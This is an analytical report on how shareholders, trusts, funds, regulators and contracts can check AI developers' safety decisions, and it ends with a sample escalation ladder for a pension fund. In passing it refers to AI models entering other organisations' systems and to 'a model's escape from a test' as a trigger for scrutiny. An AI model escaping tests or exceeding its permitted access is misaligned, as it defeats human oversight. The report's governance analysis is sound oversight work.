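| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Musk |
| OpenAI | Nobody, as it has no public shareholders | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The seven co-founders, with 50.1% | A trust elects four and the co-founders control the election of three |

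At both Alphabet and Meta, founders' shares carry ten votes each. Alphabet also has a third class of shares, Class C, which carry no votes. It pays employees in Class C shares, so it can issue stock every year without reducing the founders' control. Employees who are worried about safety therefore get no votes from their pay, although they are probably the shareholders who know most about safety.

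SpaceX gives outside shareholders the fewest ways to challenge the company. Musk controls the vote, and the $1 million minimum for filing a proposal excludes most people. Texas law also lets companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, of up to 3%, before suing directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's valuation, a 3% minimum would rule out nearly everyone except the largest institutions. At Alphabet, shareholders who lose a vote can at least file again or go to court.

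#### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI by appointing every member of the company's board. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto safety-related decisions. Microsoft owned about 27% of the company after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but the stake doesn't entitle Microsoft to choose the directors. Later funding rounds have probably reduced that share.

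The veto is formally the strongest safety power in the table, because a committee that holds it can stop a release without first winning a vote or replacing a director. But nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, so the people using the veto would mostly be overruling themselves. Gioino also reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, selected the current board.

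Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who studied Ben & Jerry's with Idan Reiter, told Gioino he has the opposite worry, that the directors are no more constrained than when they dismissed Altman in 2023. He doesn't expect the current members to do anything drastic, but he thinks a structure has to work for decades, including under people who get along less well.

The arrangement may also change before outsiders can buy shares. OpenAI agreed to it with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can hold the foundation to its focus on safety. Fried said that if investors dislike the structure, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Such a request would be a useful warning, because officials would have to decide publicly whether to weaken the veto.

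### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's founders control its general votes through one Class F share, held by a company they own, the Founder LLC. The share's weight adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of those votes, however many shares Anthropic sells. Page and Brin would lose control of Alphabet if they sold enough of their stock, but the Anthropic founders' votes hardly depend on how much equity they hold. Each has promised to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote.

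According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote inside the Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the share. Dario Amodei therefore needs three of the other six founders to agree with him, unlike Zuckerberg, who doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions require more than a simple majority.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the vote of the ordinary Class A shares, so public shareholders would decide the result. This can happen only if a founder abstains or leaves, because seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. If six remaining founders split evenly on a proposal, for example, it could pass with the support of most Class A votes. Such an outcome is unlikely, but Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no similar provision.

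The founders also own Class A shares, which raise their share of the general vote from the 50.1% attached to Class F to roughly 58%. The prospectus lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven founders together. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares in total, judging by Lichtenberg's figure that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Around a third of the total has no vote, so the founders hold about 15% of the Class A votes, or 7.5% of all general votes.

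This estimate is rough because the prospectus counts some stock options and, for Dario Amodei, other people's shares that he can vote. It is still accurate enough to help interpret Anthropic's first voting results. If the founders all oppose a safety proposal and it receives 10% of the vote, support among outside shareholders will be about 24% even at full turnout. If all outside shareholders support it, Anthropic will report about 42%.

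If fewer than three founders are eligible for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins. After that, Anthropic would take back the share without paying for it, and Class A shareholders would decide general votes. But the board would also split into three groups elected in different years, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Companies have traditionally staggered elections this way to slow hostile takeovers. Investors angry about safety would face the same delay as a hostile buyer, because they would have to win elections over several years.

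### Partners who own shares but cannot vote them

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A but no general vote. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought more Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public offering.

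All seven buyers make chips or sell computing capacity, so they profit when AI companies grow quickly. Google and Microsoft also sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's. If the buyers had votes, they would be captured holders, or rivals with a say in a competitor's affairs. Class N shares avoid both problems because they carry no votes. If a partner sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which do carry votes. Such sales would divide the public's 49.9% of the vote among more shares and leave the founders' majority unchanged.

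Partners can still apply pressure through contracts. Suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing, which deliveries trigger a payment, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that having such rights does not prove that anyone has used them to influence the company.

The size of Anthropic's bills may matter more than any supplier's intentions. The company has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year from 30 September 2026, nearly all for computing. The listing raised enough to cover that year, but the company's commitments over a longer period total roughly $900 billion. A company with costs this large needs new models to sell. The founders can outvote shareholders who object to a delay, but the company must still pay its suppliers.

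### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four directors through a single Class T share, which carries no vote on shareholder proposals. It has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, and one of those seats has an additional approval requirement.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Neither public shareholders nor any government has a role in choosing them.

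The original design of Anthropic's trust gave investors a way to remove it. Anthropic's advisers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise over time because the advisers thought commitment to the mission would matter more as the technology grew more powerful. Fried and Reiter, who call this a "kill switch", noted in May 2026 that Anthropic had not published its full details.

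An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If Amazon and Google could vote to abolish the trust, the trustees might protect the mission only until doing so became expensive.

The share classes that came with the listing weaken that objection and raise another. Amazon and Google have no general vote, so the main threat now comes from the founders and employees, who Mowshowitz thinks can overrule the trust together. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares for votes of this kind, which have no economic value and carry votes only on a few matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as specified protections.

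The employees' role is a safeguard if they disagree with the founders. Many people joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, so they may consent less readily than a supplier who wants to sell more chips. But they also own stock and work for the founders. OpenAI's employees had no formal power in 2023 and still forced the board to take Altman back. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, and in a similar crisis they might use it to back the chief executive against the trustees.

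A trust has to stay acceptable to whoever can remove it, whether investors or the founders and employees whose decisions it is supposed to check.

### Whether the trust is a safety check

A safety check on a release needs someone who learns about the danger in time, has the power to act, and is willing to use that power against the company's wishes. Anthropic's trustees cannot make everyday decisions, and according to Popular AI they cannot set the company's strategy either. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that a company spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee.

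Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic is about to release a model they consider dangerous. They can advise the company against it. If that fails, they have to persuade the four Class T directors to intervene, or replace them with people who will. Those four would then need to outvote the other three directors and order management to stop the release, perhaps dismissing the chief executive. If the release is a week away, the model will probably be out before they finish. The trust is better suited to changing the company's direction over several years.

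The trustees' backgrounds fit that slower role. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, according to Lichtenberg. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on security. They have much experience of high-stakes decisions, but none of them made a career in AI safety. An earlier trustee, Paul Christiano, did, and he founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under human control.

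The board has a safety and risk committee that could act faster. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom the trust appointed, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has relevant experience because his company cannot sell a drug until regulators approve it. The committee would be a much stronger check if the company needed its approval for each release of a dangerous model, much as OpenAI's foundation can veto such a release.

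The trust is more independent than OpenAI's foundation, because its trustees are separate from Anthropic's board and do not own Anthropic's shares. But the nominating committee that receives notice of new trustees includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. She can serve on it because Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from the usual requirement that nominating committees consist of independent directors. The notice doesn't let her block an appointment, but it gives management a chance to object before the trustees decide.

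Fried thinks the trust's weakness has an advantage. He told Gioino that guardians who know others can remove them will push the company in a certain direction without going too far, and are therefore less likely to cause a disaster like the one at Ben & Jerry's. This should reassure anyone worried mainly about reckless guardians, but the same caution would make the trustees slow to oppose a reckless release.

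The trust has not yet faced a public test. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, the sort of decision the trustees exist to consider. If they objected, they did so privately and did not prevail. They may instead have agreed, perhaps because they thought pausing alone would achieve little.

For now, the trust is better described as an insulated body that chooses directors than as a safety check. It could become a safety check if it gained the right to see test results before a release and to delay the release while the board considered them. One case in which the trustees replaced a director over safety, and the founders accepted it, would be better evidence that the trust works as a check than anything in the prospectus.

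Investors who want to influence Anthropic can still use the trust. The founders will decide whether a proposal passes, but the whole board decides how to respond to a non-binding vote, and the trust elects most of the board. A proposal that loses by a wide margin could still persuade four directors. Its sponsors would do well to send the trustees the letter they send to shareholders.

### Whether index funds restrain managers

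At Microsoft and Amazon, index funds matter more than founders, so much depends on how the fund managers vote. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that index fund managers have strong incentives to spend too little on overseeing companies and to defer too much to executives.

An invented example shows the first incentive. A manager's funds own 5% of an AI developer worth $2 trillion, a stake of $100 billion, and charge clients 0.05% a year. If better safety oversight raised the developer's value by 1%, the clients would gain $1 billion, but the manager would collect only $500,000 more in annual fees. Rival funds that track the same index would earn the same return without paying for the work, so the manager could not use the result to attract clients.

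Fund managers' incentive to defer to executives is partly commercial. They want to run companies' retirement plans, and executives may prefer to give that business to a manager who votes with them. Managers this large also have to worry that politicians may restrict them if they appear to be running the economy. Both incentives are especially strong with AI developers, because they are among the largest companies in the world and the government has taken a close interest in them.

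Appel, Gormley and Keim (2016) found in *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* that index funds improve governance. They compared otherwise similar companies on either side of the cutoff between the Russell 1000, an index of roughly the thousand largest American companies, and the Russell 2000, which contains the next two thousand. Each index gives more weight to its larger members, so index funds buy much more of a company at the top of the Russell 2000 than of a slightly larger one at the bottom of the Russell 1000.

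Companies that had more passive owners for this reason ended up with more independent directors, fewer takeover defences and more equal voting rights. They also performed better in the longer term. The researchers think the funds achieved this by holding too many votes for managers to ignore.

Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do Index Funds Monitor?* They found that index funds were less likely to vote against management on contentious governance questions than active funds, whose managers choose which shares to own. They found no evidence that index funds made up for this by talking to companies effectively. Where index funds owned more, boards became less independent and executives' pay depended less on performance.

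The two studies conflict on board independence, probably in part because their methods differ. Researchers have long disagreed about how to use the Russell indexes properly, because companies near the boundary can differ in ways that are easy to miss. Appel and colleagues also studied the years from 1998 to 2006, when many companies still lacked basic shareholder protections and funds could do a lot of good by asking all of them for the same few changes.

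Both studies fit fairly well with the narrower conclusion that index funds are likely to be better allies on general governance rules than on the details of AI safety. An index fund manager can easily adopt a rule, such as support for equal voting rights, and apply it to thousands of companies. Working out whether one particular developer tests its models properly takes much more work.

### How index funds vote on AI

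The vote totals support that conclusion, although they show only part of how the funds voted. BlackRock was the largest outside shareholder that Alphabet disclosed in 2026, with 2.5% of all votes, or about 355 million. The proposal on water use and AI received 185 million votes in total, so BlackRock cannot have cast all its votes in favour.

By contrast, BlackRock probably cast most of its votes for the proposal on equal voting rights, against the board's advice. If all the Class B shares were voted against the proposal, only about 165 million other votes were against it or abstentions, less than half of BlackRock's holding. BlackRock could support the proposal knowing that the founders would defeat it anyway, so this is weak evidence of how it would vote if its support could decide the outcome.

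Similar reasoning applies to companies without a controlling founder. The climate proposal at Amazon won about a fifth of the vote in both 2025 and 2026. If the three largest index fund managers cast about a quarter of the votes there, as they do at the average large company, they cannot all have supported it in either year. The proposal for an AI advisory council won 0.001%, so they must have opposed it almost entirely. Of the AI proposals at Microsoft and Amazon, only the two on human rights at Microsoft won more than a quarter of the vote.

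The funds may have had good reasons to reject the proposals. Several were vague or asked for information that companies already published, and active investors rejected them too. An investor who wants index funds to support a safety proposal should probably write it as a rule that any AI developer could follow. For example, a request that every developer state in its board's documents who can stop a release would suit a fund's general voting policy, but a request that Amazon change how it tests one model would not.

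### Passing the vote to clients

Some fund managers now let clients choose how to vote their share of a fund's stock. BlackRock began doing so with large institutions in 2022, and Vanguard and State Street followed with their own programmes. Clients usually pick a voting policy from a short list rather than vote on each proposal. The options include following the board, following a proxy adviser's recommendations, and leaving the decision to the fund manager.

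These programmes would have to become very popular to change the result of a vote on AI. Suppose index funds cast 25% of the votes at Microsoft and oppose a safety proposal that wins 10%. If clients who own a fifth of the funds' shares chose their own voting policies, and half of those shares were voted in favour, support would rise to 12.5% and the proposal would still lose heavily.

Voting choice can also reduce support for a proposal. If a fund manager would have voted for equal voting rights, every client who chooses to follow the board takes votes away from the proposal. The manager also has fewer votes to bargain with in private talks with a company. But a pension fund that cares about AI risk no longer has to accept the manager's judgement if one of the policies on the list covers the subject. A policy written for climate change and executive pay may give no useful guidance on a proposal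 about dangerous models.

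## When a bad rating or a protest vote should bring closer scrutiny

A pension fund whose AI proposal wins 10% of the vote at Microsoft has to decide whether to drop the subject, ask again or do something stronger. If it decides this before the vote, it is less likely to give up out of embarrassment or escalate out of anger, and it can tell the board what to expect. Company law, voting policies and bank regulation already contain escalation thresholds, and researchers have studied the effects of some of the older ones.

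### The American rule on asking again

In the United States, Rule 14a-8 lets a company leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot for about three years if a recent proposal on substantially the same subject received too little support. The SEC (2020) raised the required support from 3% to 5% for subjects voted on once in the past five years, from 6% to 15% for those voted on twice, and from 10% to 25% for those voted on three or more times.

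The votes of Alphabet's founders count towards the total, so a proposal they oppose needs about 38% of the other votes to reach 15% of the total, and about 63% to reach 25%. It could win 60% of the other votes three years in a row and still lose its place on the ballot.

The rule already affects AI proposals. The proposal on training data received about 12% of the vote at Alphabet and 10% at Meta in both 2025 and 2026. It needed 15% on the second vote, so either company can exclude it in 2027, even though it had the support of about 31% of the votes cast by Alphabet's outside shareholders.

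The sponsor could file on a different subject, such as whether the company follows its safety framework. If the company insisted that the subject was the same, no official would settle the dispute. If the SEC later rescinds the whole rule, the resubmission thresholds will disappear too.

A rule that retires unpopular subjects can also retire early warnings, such as the ones Meta's shareholders gave about child safety.

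### Britain's 20% rule

The UK Corporate Governance Code expects a company to respond when 20% or more of the votes go against the board's recommendation. The company should explain how it will consult shareholders, then publish an update within six months of the meeting, according to Investor Forum's *Thinking Aloud Contentious Votes* (2022). Because the rule refers to the board's recommendation, it also applies when at least 20% of votes support a shareholder proposal that the board opposes. The rule doesn't remove any director, and a company can depart from the code if it explains why.

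The Investment Association, which represents British fund managers, also kept a public register of these votes from 2017. The government ended the register in October 2025, but the 20% rule remains in place. IPE reported that the minister responsible said the register duplicated the code. The Investment Association's *Comment on the discontinuation of the Public Register* (2025) maintains that the register had achieved its purpose of getting boards to engage with shareholders.

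The register probably encouraged companies to acknowledge dissent. In its first year, 55% of the companies concerned made a public statement about the dissent, and by the third year more than 80% did, according to the Investment Association's *Shareholder dissent hits a quarter of FTSE All Share companies in 2019*.

There is less sign that companies fixed what shareholders disliked. Professional Adviser's *IA warns 32 FTSE All-Share 'worst offenders' of shareholder revolts* reports that 32 companies appeared on the register for the same resolutions in both 2017 and 2018. Investor Forum found that shareholders contested 19.2% of votes on annual pay reports in 2022, up from 12.1% in 2020. Shareholders may have become stricter, so the rise does not prove that companies ignored them.

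Some resolutions get less than 80% support for reasons unrelated to how well the company governs itself. Equiniti's *The Public Register Is Gone; Shareholder Dissent Remains* (2026) counted 52 resolutions below that level among about 3,800 between January and May 2026. Nineteen were about pay, 13 were about electing directors, and 14 were about permission to issue or buy back shares. Neither ISS nor Glass Lewis had advised against any of those 14. Equiniti thinks the main cause was the mix of shareholders at these companies, since some groups regularly produce low support for such requests.

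More than a quarter of the alarms were therefore probably false. But a British company has to do little more after a false alarm than write a few paragraphs of explanation, so a lot of false alarms are tolerable. The Capital Markets Industry Taskforce, a group of finance executives, called the threshold "arbitrary and distorting" and wanted to abolish it, according to Board Agenda's *Proxy adviser warns LSE over governance* (2023). Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but this matters much more when the consequence is severe.

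### Australia's two strikes

Australia introduced a more severe consequence in 2011. Its listed companies had held non-binding votes on executive pay since 2005, and most had ignored the results. Under the new rule:

1. A company receives a "strike" if at least 25% of the votes cast oppose its annual pay report. The executives and directors whose pay the report covers cannot vote.
2. In its next report, the company must explain what it has done about shareholders' concerns.
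3. If at least 25% oppose that report too, shareholders vote at the same meeting on whether to "spill" the board.
4. If a majority votes for a spill, the company must hold another meeting within 90 days, at which every director except the chief executive has to stand for re-election.

*Lower Defeat Thresholds for Minority Shareholders and Corporate Governance* provides the most detailed evidence on the rule. It uses votes at Australian companies from 2006 to 2014 to compare companies where 25–50% of votes opposed the pay report with those where less than 25% did, before and after the rule changed. A 30% opposition vote had no formal consequence in 2009 but counted as a strike in 2012.

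After the rule took effect, companies with 25–50% opposition cut their chief executive's pay by about a third on average in the following year, relative to the comparison companies. Independent directors became 6.6 percentage points more likely to leave within a year. Directors who chaired the pay committee lost about 29% of their seats on other boards. Chief executives were no more likely than before to lose their jobs.

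The researchers call this evidence suggestive rather than causal, because companies do not receive strikes at random. Grosse, Kean and Scott had earlier found that companies with strikes cut short-term bonuses but not total pay. Both results suggest that boards acted, but to different degrees.

Shareholders have very rarely removed a board under the two-strikes rule. *An uneasy balancing act for Australia's two-strikes rule* (Giblin, 2026) reports that shareholders at the 300 largest listed companies voted on 20 spills in 2025, with support in the low single digits. In the rule's first three years, no sitting director lost a seat at a spill meeting, according to Guerdon Associates' *Two strikes rule on remuneration report voting*. Directors may dislike the public warning more than they fear dismissal. The study attributes the rule's effect to the low threshold rather than the threat of a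 spill, but the two are hard to separate because a company with a first strike faces a possible spill the following year.

Critics of the rule told Giblin that it gives a dissatisfied quarter of shareholders too much power, and that investors use pay votes to complain about performance or strategy. The evidence on the second claim conflicts. *Lower Defeat Thresholds for Minority Shareholders and Corporate Governance* found that companies with unusually high pay were more likely to receive a strike, while companies with poor financial results were not. Grosse and colleagues, who used only the first two years of data, found no link with pay. If investors do use the vote for other complaints, a board may not know what to fix. A board would have the same problem after a safety vote on a proposal that combined several demands.

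Consultants quoted by Giblin say the rule has also pushed companies towards similar pay plans, because an unusual plan is more likely to upset somebody. AI developers could likewise copy whichever safety framework provoked the least opposition, even if another suited their models better.

Globe International is the most useful precedent for founder-controlled AI companies. In November 2012 its shareholders delivered a second strike and voted to spill the board. The law had barred the chief executive and his brothers, who owned 69% of the shares, from the pay vote, but it let them vote in the board election that followed. The chief executive and the chairman said publicly that they would use those shares to re-elect the existing directors. A protest vote that excludes insiders is of limited use if the insiders can vote at the next stage.

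### Proxy advisers and banks

Proxy advisers set thresholds in their published voting policies. According to Today in the Markets, ISS reviews a company's response when its pay vote receives less than 70% support, and may advise investors to oppose the pay plan or the directors if the response was inadequate. Glass Lewis expects a response when 20% of votes oppose management. Since 2025 it has also expected boards to engage with shareholders after a shareholder proposal wins more than 30% of votes. At companies with dual-class shares, it considers how shareholders unconnected to management voted.

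These rules leave room for judgement, since an adviser can accept a company's explanation and investors can reject the adviser's advice. They also may not last, because Glass Lewis announced in 2025 that it would stop offering a standard voting policy in 2027. An investor that wants to rely on a 30% rule should write it into its own policy.

American bank regulation leaves much less to judgement. Since 1991, federal law has sorted banks by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors do. A bank whose capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets must submit a plan to rebuild it and limit its growth. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its total assets, regulators must normally close it or take it over within 90 days. Congress made these steps nearly automatic because regulators in the 1980s had let failing savings institutions stay open, which increased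 the eventual losses.

Examiners also give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5 that covers its management as well as its finances. Supervisors usually examine poorly rated banks more often and give them tougher orders, but they have a lot of discretion over when to act.

Neither the automatic capital rule nor the examiners made Silicon Valley Bank fix its problems before it collapsed in March 2023. The rule relied on a measure that left out most of the losses on the bank's bonds, so the bank was still in the top capital category. The examiners had found serious weaknesses in how the bank managed risk, but they moved too slowly.

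| Rule | Threshold | What counts | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US resubmission | Below 5%, 15% or 25% support | Votes for and against, including founders' | The company may exclude the proposal | The company |
| UK code | 20% against the board's recommendation | All votes cast | An explanation and an update | The company |
| Australian two strikes | 25% against the pay report, twice | Votes cast, without those of people whose pay is at issue | A vote on whether directors must stand again | Shareholders |
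| ISS on pay | Below 70% support | Votes cast | A review, and possibly advice to oppose directors | The adviser, then investors |
| US bank capital | Several fixed levels | Capital relative to assets | Limits on growth, and eventually closure | The regulator, with little discretion |

### Choosing a threshold

Opposition of exactly 25% doesn't seem to have any special effect. In Australia, companies with 25–30%, 35–40% and 45–50% opposition made pay cuts of similar size. A threshold mainly needs to be low enough for shareholders to reach it sometimes and high enough that boards can't dismiss the result as the view of a small fringe. AI proposals typically receive about 10% support, so they would hardly ever reach a threshold of 25% of all votes.

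Whether a threshold is measured against votes cast or all shares can matter as much as the percentage chosen. PwC's *The impact of the two-strikes rule on pay and productivity* objects that Australia sets the threshold at 25% of votes cast instead of 25% of all shares. At a meeting with 60% turnout, holders of 15% of the shares could cause a strike. But counting all shares would treat shareholders who didn't vote as if they supported the board.

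Founders' votes distort the result much more. Of the 15 AI-related proposals from the latest meetings at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, only the two on human rights at Microsoft won more than 20% of the reported vote. Without founders' votes, three more would pass 20%: the training data proposals at Alphabet and Meta, and the one on false information at Alphabet. Only the training data proposal at Alphabet would pass 30%. An investor should therefore base the threshold on outside votes.

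Judging a proposal by its share of the outside vote creates a conflict with the federal rule, which uses the total vote. At Alphabet, a proposal with 31% of the outside vote could justify a stronger step under the investor's own policy, yet the company could exclude it next time because it won only 12% of the total. The investor needs to know what it will do if that happens.

Waiting for a second breach gives a company time to respond, but it adds less information about shareholders' opinions, which rarely change much in a year. *Lower Defeat Thresholds for Minority Shareholders and Corporate Governance* cites regulators' figures showing that nearly two-thirds of the 200 largest Australian companies had similar results in their 2016 and 2017 pay votes. A second bad grade can be more informative than a second bad vote, because reviewers' judgements contain random error that may not recur.

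An investor can commit to a review whenever a company crosses the threshold but leave the outcome to its own discretion. The automatic review prevents people from finding excuses to do nothing, and discretion over the outcome lets them take account of facts that no one foresaw when setting the rule. The British rule works roughly this way, except that the company reviews itself.

### False alarms and missed cases

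Suppose a rater scores 100 companies from 0 to 100. Twenty are unsafe and deserve a score of 45, while the other 80 are sound and deserve 55. The published scores differ from the deserved ones by random errors, which are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. An investor wants to investigate the unsafe companies but sees only the published scores.

| The investor investigates if the score is | Unsafe companies found | Unsafe companies missed | Sound companies investigated |
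|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Below 50 | 17 | 3 | 13 |
| Below 55 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Below 50 in two editions running | 14 | 6 | 2 |

If the investor raises the cutoff from 50 to 55, they find about three more unsafe companies but also have to investigate 27 more sound ones. That might be worthwhile if investigating means sending a letter, but clearly not if it means replacing the board. Investors can therefore use sensitive triggers for minor steps, but they need stronger evidence before taking drastic ones.

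Requiring two scores below 50 produces about as many false alarms as requiring one score below 45, but identifies four more unsafe companies. However, the investor has to wait for the second edition, and an unsafe company could release a model in the meantime. The advantage also depends on the errors being independent. If the rater misunderstood a company's whistleblowing policy in winter and repeated the mistake in summer, the second score would add nothing.

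False alarms also make up a larger share of flags when unsafe companies are rare. If only five of the 100 companies were unsafe, a cutoff of 50 would flag about four of them and 15 of the sound ones. Most of the companies under investigation would then be sound, even though the rater was just as accurate as before.

Nobody knows how large the random error is in the AI Safety Index, partly because the individual reviewers' grades are confidential. But even a small error could change some companies' grades. In summer 2026, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI got an F with a score of 0.65, 0.05 short of a D-. A rule that punished every F would have punished xAI over that small gap, although xAI's score had also fallen 0.52 points since the winter edition, far too much for rounding to explain.

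Investors can reduce the problem by using numerical scores instead of letter grades and by requiring a higher score to end scrutiny than to avoid it in the first place. For example, a score below 1.3 might start an inquiry that continues until the company reaches 1.5. A company would then not escape scrutiny just because one reviewer scored it generously.

None of this helps if the score measures the wrong thing, as Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio did. The four companies whose models entered other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 had the four highest overall grades. A trigger based only on low grades would have missed all of them except Meta, which had scored low in earlier editions. So some triggers should be events, such as a serious incident or a broken promise.

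### What could follow a bad grade

No public law or voting policy appears to attach an automatic consequence to a grade from an AI scorecard, so somebody has to choose to act on an F. The table lists the main steps and whether each works against a founder who controls the vote.

| Step | Who can take it | Effect at a founder-controlled company |
|---|---|---|
| Private talks | Large investors and customers | Depends on whether the founder will listen |
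| Public letter | Anyone | Works as publicity |
| Shareholder proposal | Shareholders who qualify to file | Cannot pass, but reveals outside support |
| Votes against directors | Shareholders | Cannot remove them, but reveals outside support |
| Sale of shares | Investors who do not have to track an index | Leaves the founder in control, but may make it dearer to raise money |
| Lawsuit | Shareholders, injured people and state officials | Can succeed without the founder's consent |
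| Purchasing or insurance conditions | Customers and insurers | Work if the company needs the contract or the cover |
| Independent audit | The company, or somebody able to require one | Needs the founder's consent, a contract, a settlement or a law |
| Official inquiry | Regulators and prosecutors | Can proceed without the founder's consent |

An investor in Microsoft or Amazon can take these steps roughly in order, because a board that ignores a polite letter could eventually lose a vote. The board of a founder-controlled company doesn't face that threat, so the steps that depend on votes are useful mainly as evidence of what outsiders want. An investor who wants to change Meta or SpaceX should put less effort into winning votes and more into lawsuits, contracts and officials.

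#### Looking at the board's records

Delaware law gives shareholders with a proper purpose the right to inspect certain company records, including board minutes, no matter who controls the vote. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it.

A bad grade would probably not be enough to justify closer scrutiny, since the company could reply that the reviewers disagreed with its policies. A 30% protest vote wouldn't be enough either, because it shows only that some shareholders are unhappy. An investor would have a better case with specific evidence, such as an employee's account of managers skipping a test that the safety framework required. Board minutes could then show whether the directors knew about it.

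Anthropic is a Delaware company, so its new shareholders can use this right even though its founders hold a majority of the votes. SpaceX shareholders would find it harder to sue over any wrongdoing they discovered, because Texas law lets the company require anyone who sues on its behalf to hold a minimum stake of up to 3%.

#### Writing a grade into a contract

Customers could attach consequences to a grade by writing it into their contracts. A city government that buys a chatbot might require any supplier with two consecutive scores below 1.3 to arrange an independent audit within 90 days or lose the contract. This would also work for OpenAI, which has no public shareholders.

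An insurer could do the same by charging more for a policy, or declining to sell one, if the developer refused an inspection. But insurers can set conditions only for risks they are willing to cover, and those may not include the catastrophic risks that matter most.

Credit ratings show the danger of relying on grades in this way. American regulators once used them in many rules, for example to decide which bonds a bank or money-market fund could safely hold. This made a good rating very valuable to the companies paying for it. Rating agencies gave their highest grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and in 2010 Congress told regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules.

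AI developers do not pay the Future of Life Institute for their grades, which avoids the worst conflicts of interest. But its seven volunteer reviewers rely mostly on information that the companies supply. If a grade decided who won large government contracts, developers would have much more reason to pressure the reviewers, threaten lawsuits or withhold unflattering facts. A safer contract would use a low grade to trigger an audit and base any penalty on what the auditor found.

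### Where scrutiny is compulsory

The European Commission has the strongest powers to investigate a developer without its consent. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

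Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientific experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission then decides whether to use its powers to investigate. Raters cannot issue an alert themselves, but they can give the panel evidence.

The evidence behind a grade would be more useful to these experts than the grade. An official can't tell from an F which duty a company has neglected. It is much easier to follow up the AI Safety Index reviewers' finding that xAI's framework does not establish who decides on releases, especially because xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code, but the law still applies to the company.

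In the United States, states have gone further than the federal government. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Because these audits will happen regardless of ratings or votes, they can catch a problem at a company with excellent grades and satisfied shareholders. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no comparable duty.

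Officials can also get a single company to accept an auditor, as the states did with Meta in its child safety settlement. Investors who want an audit of Meta's AI models may do better to take their evidence to the same officials than to file another proposal.

If audits were compulsory, investors using ratings and votes could ask what a company's board had done about the auditor's findings, instead of trying to work out from public documents whether the company had tested a model. Until 2028, most American developers can still refuse a request for an outside inspection.

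### A sample ladder

The table illustrates how a pension fund might arrange its steps. It is not an existing policy, and a fund would need to adjust the numbers. The scores are overall scores in the AI Safety Index, where 1.3 is the lowest score that earns a D+.

| Step | What triggers it | What the fund does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask | A score below 1.3, a model's escape from a test, or a weakened safety promise | Asks the company privately who can stop a release and what it has changed, and allows 60 days for an answer |
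| 2. Go public | No adequate answer, or a second consecutive score below 1.3 | Publishes its questions and files a proposal |
| 3. Demand an audit | The proposal wins 30% of outside votes and the company publishes no response within six months, or the company keeps it off the ballot | Opposes the responsible directors and asks for an independent audit |
| 4. Involve officials | The company refuses the audit | Gives its evidence to regulators, or goes to court if it has grounds |

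A company leaves the ladder when it has answered the fund's questions and its score is at least 1.5. If the fund finds evidence that a company broke the law or concealed a serious incident, the fund goes straight to the fourth step. A company that promptly reports its own incident gets only a private letter, since a harsher response would encourage other companies to keep quiet.

#### Meta

Meta scored 1.06 in summer 2025 and 1.10 that winter. The fund would therefore have written to the company in July 2025 and made its concerns public in December, perhaps just in time to file a shareholder proposal for the 2026 annual meeting.

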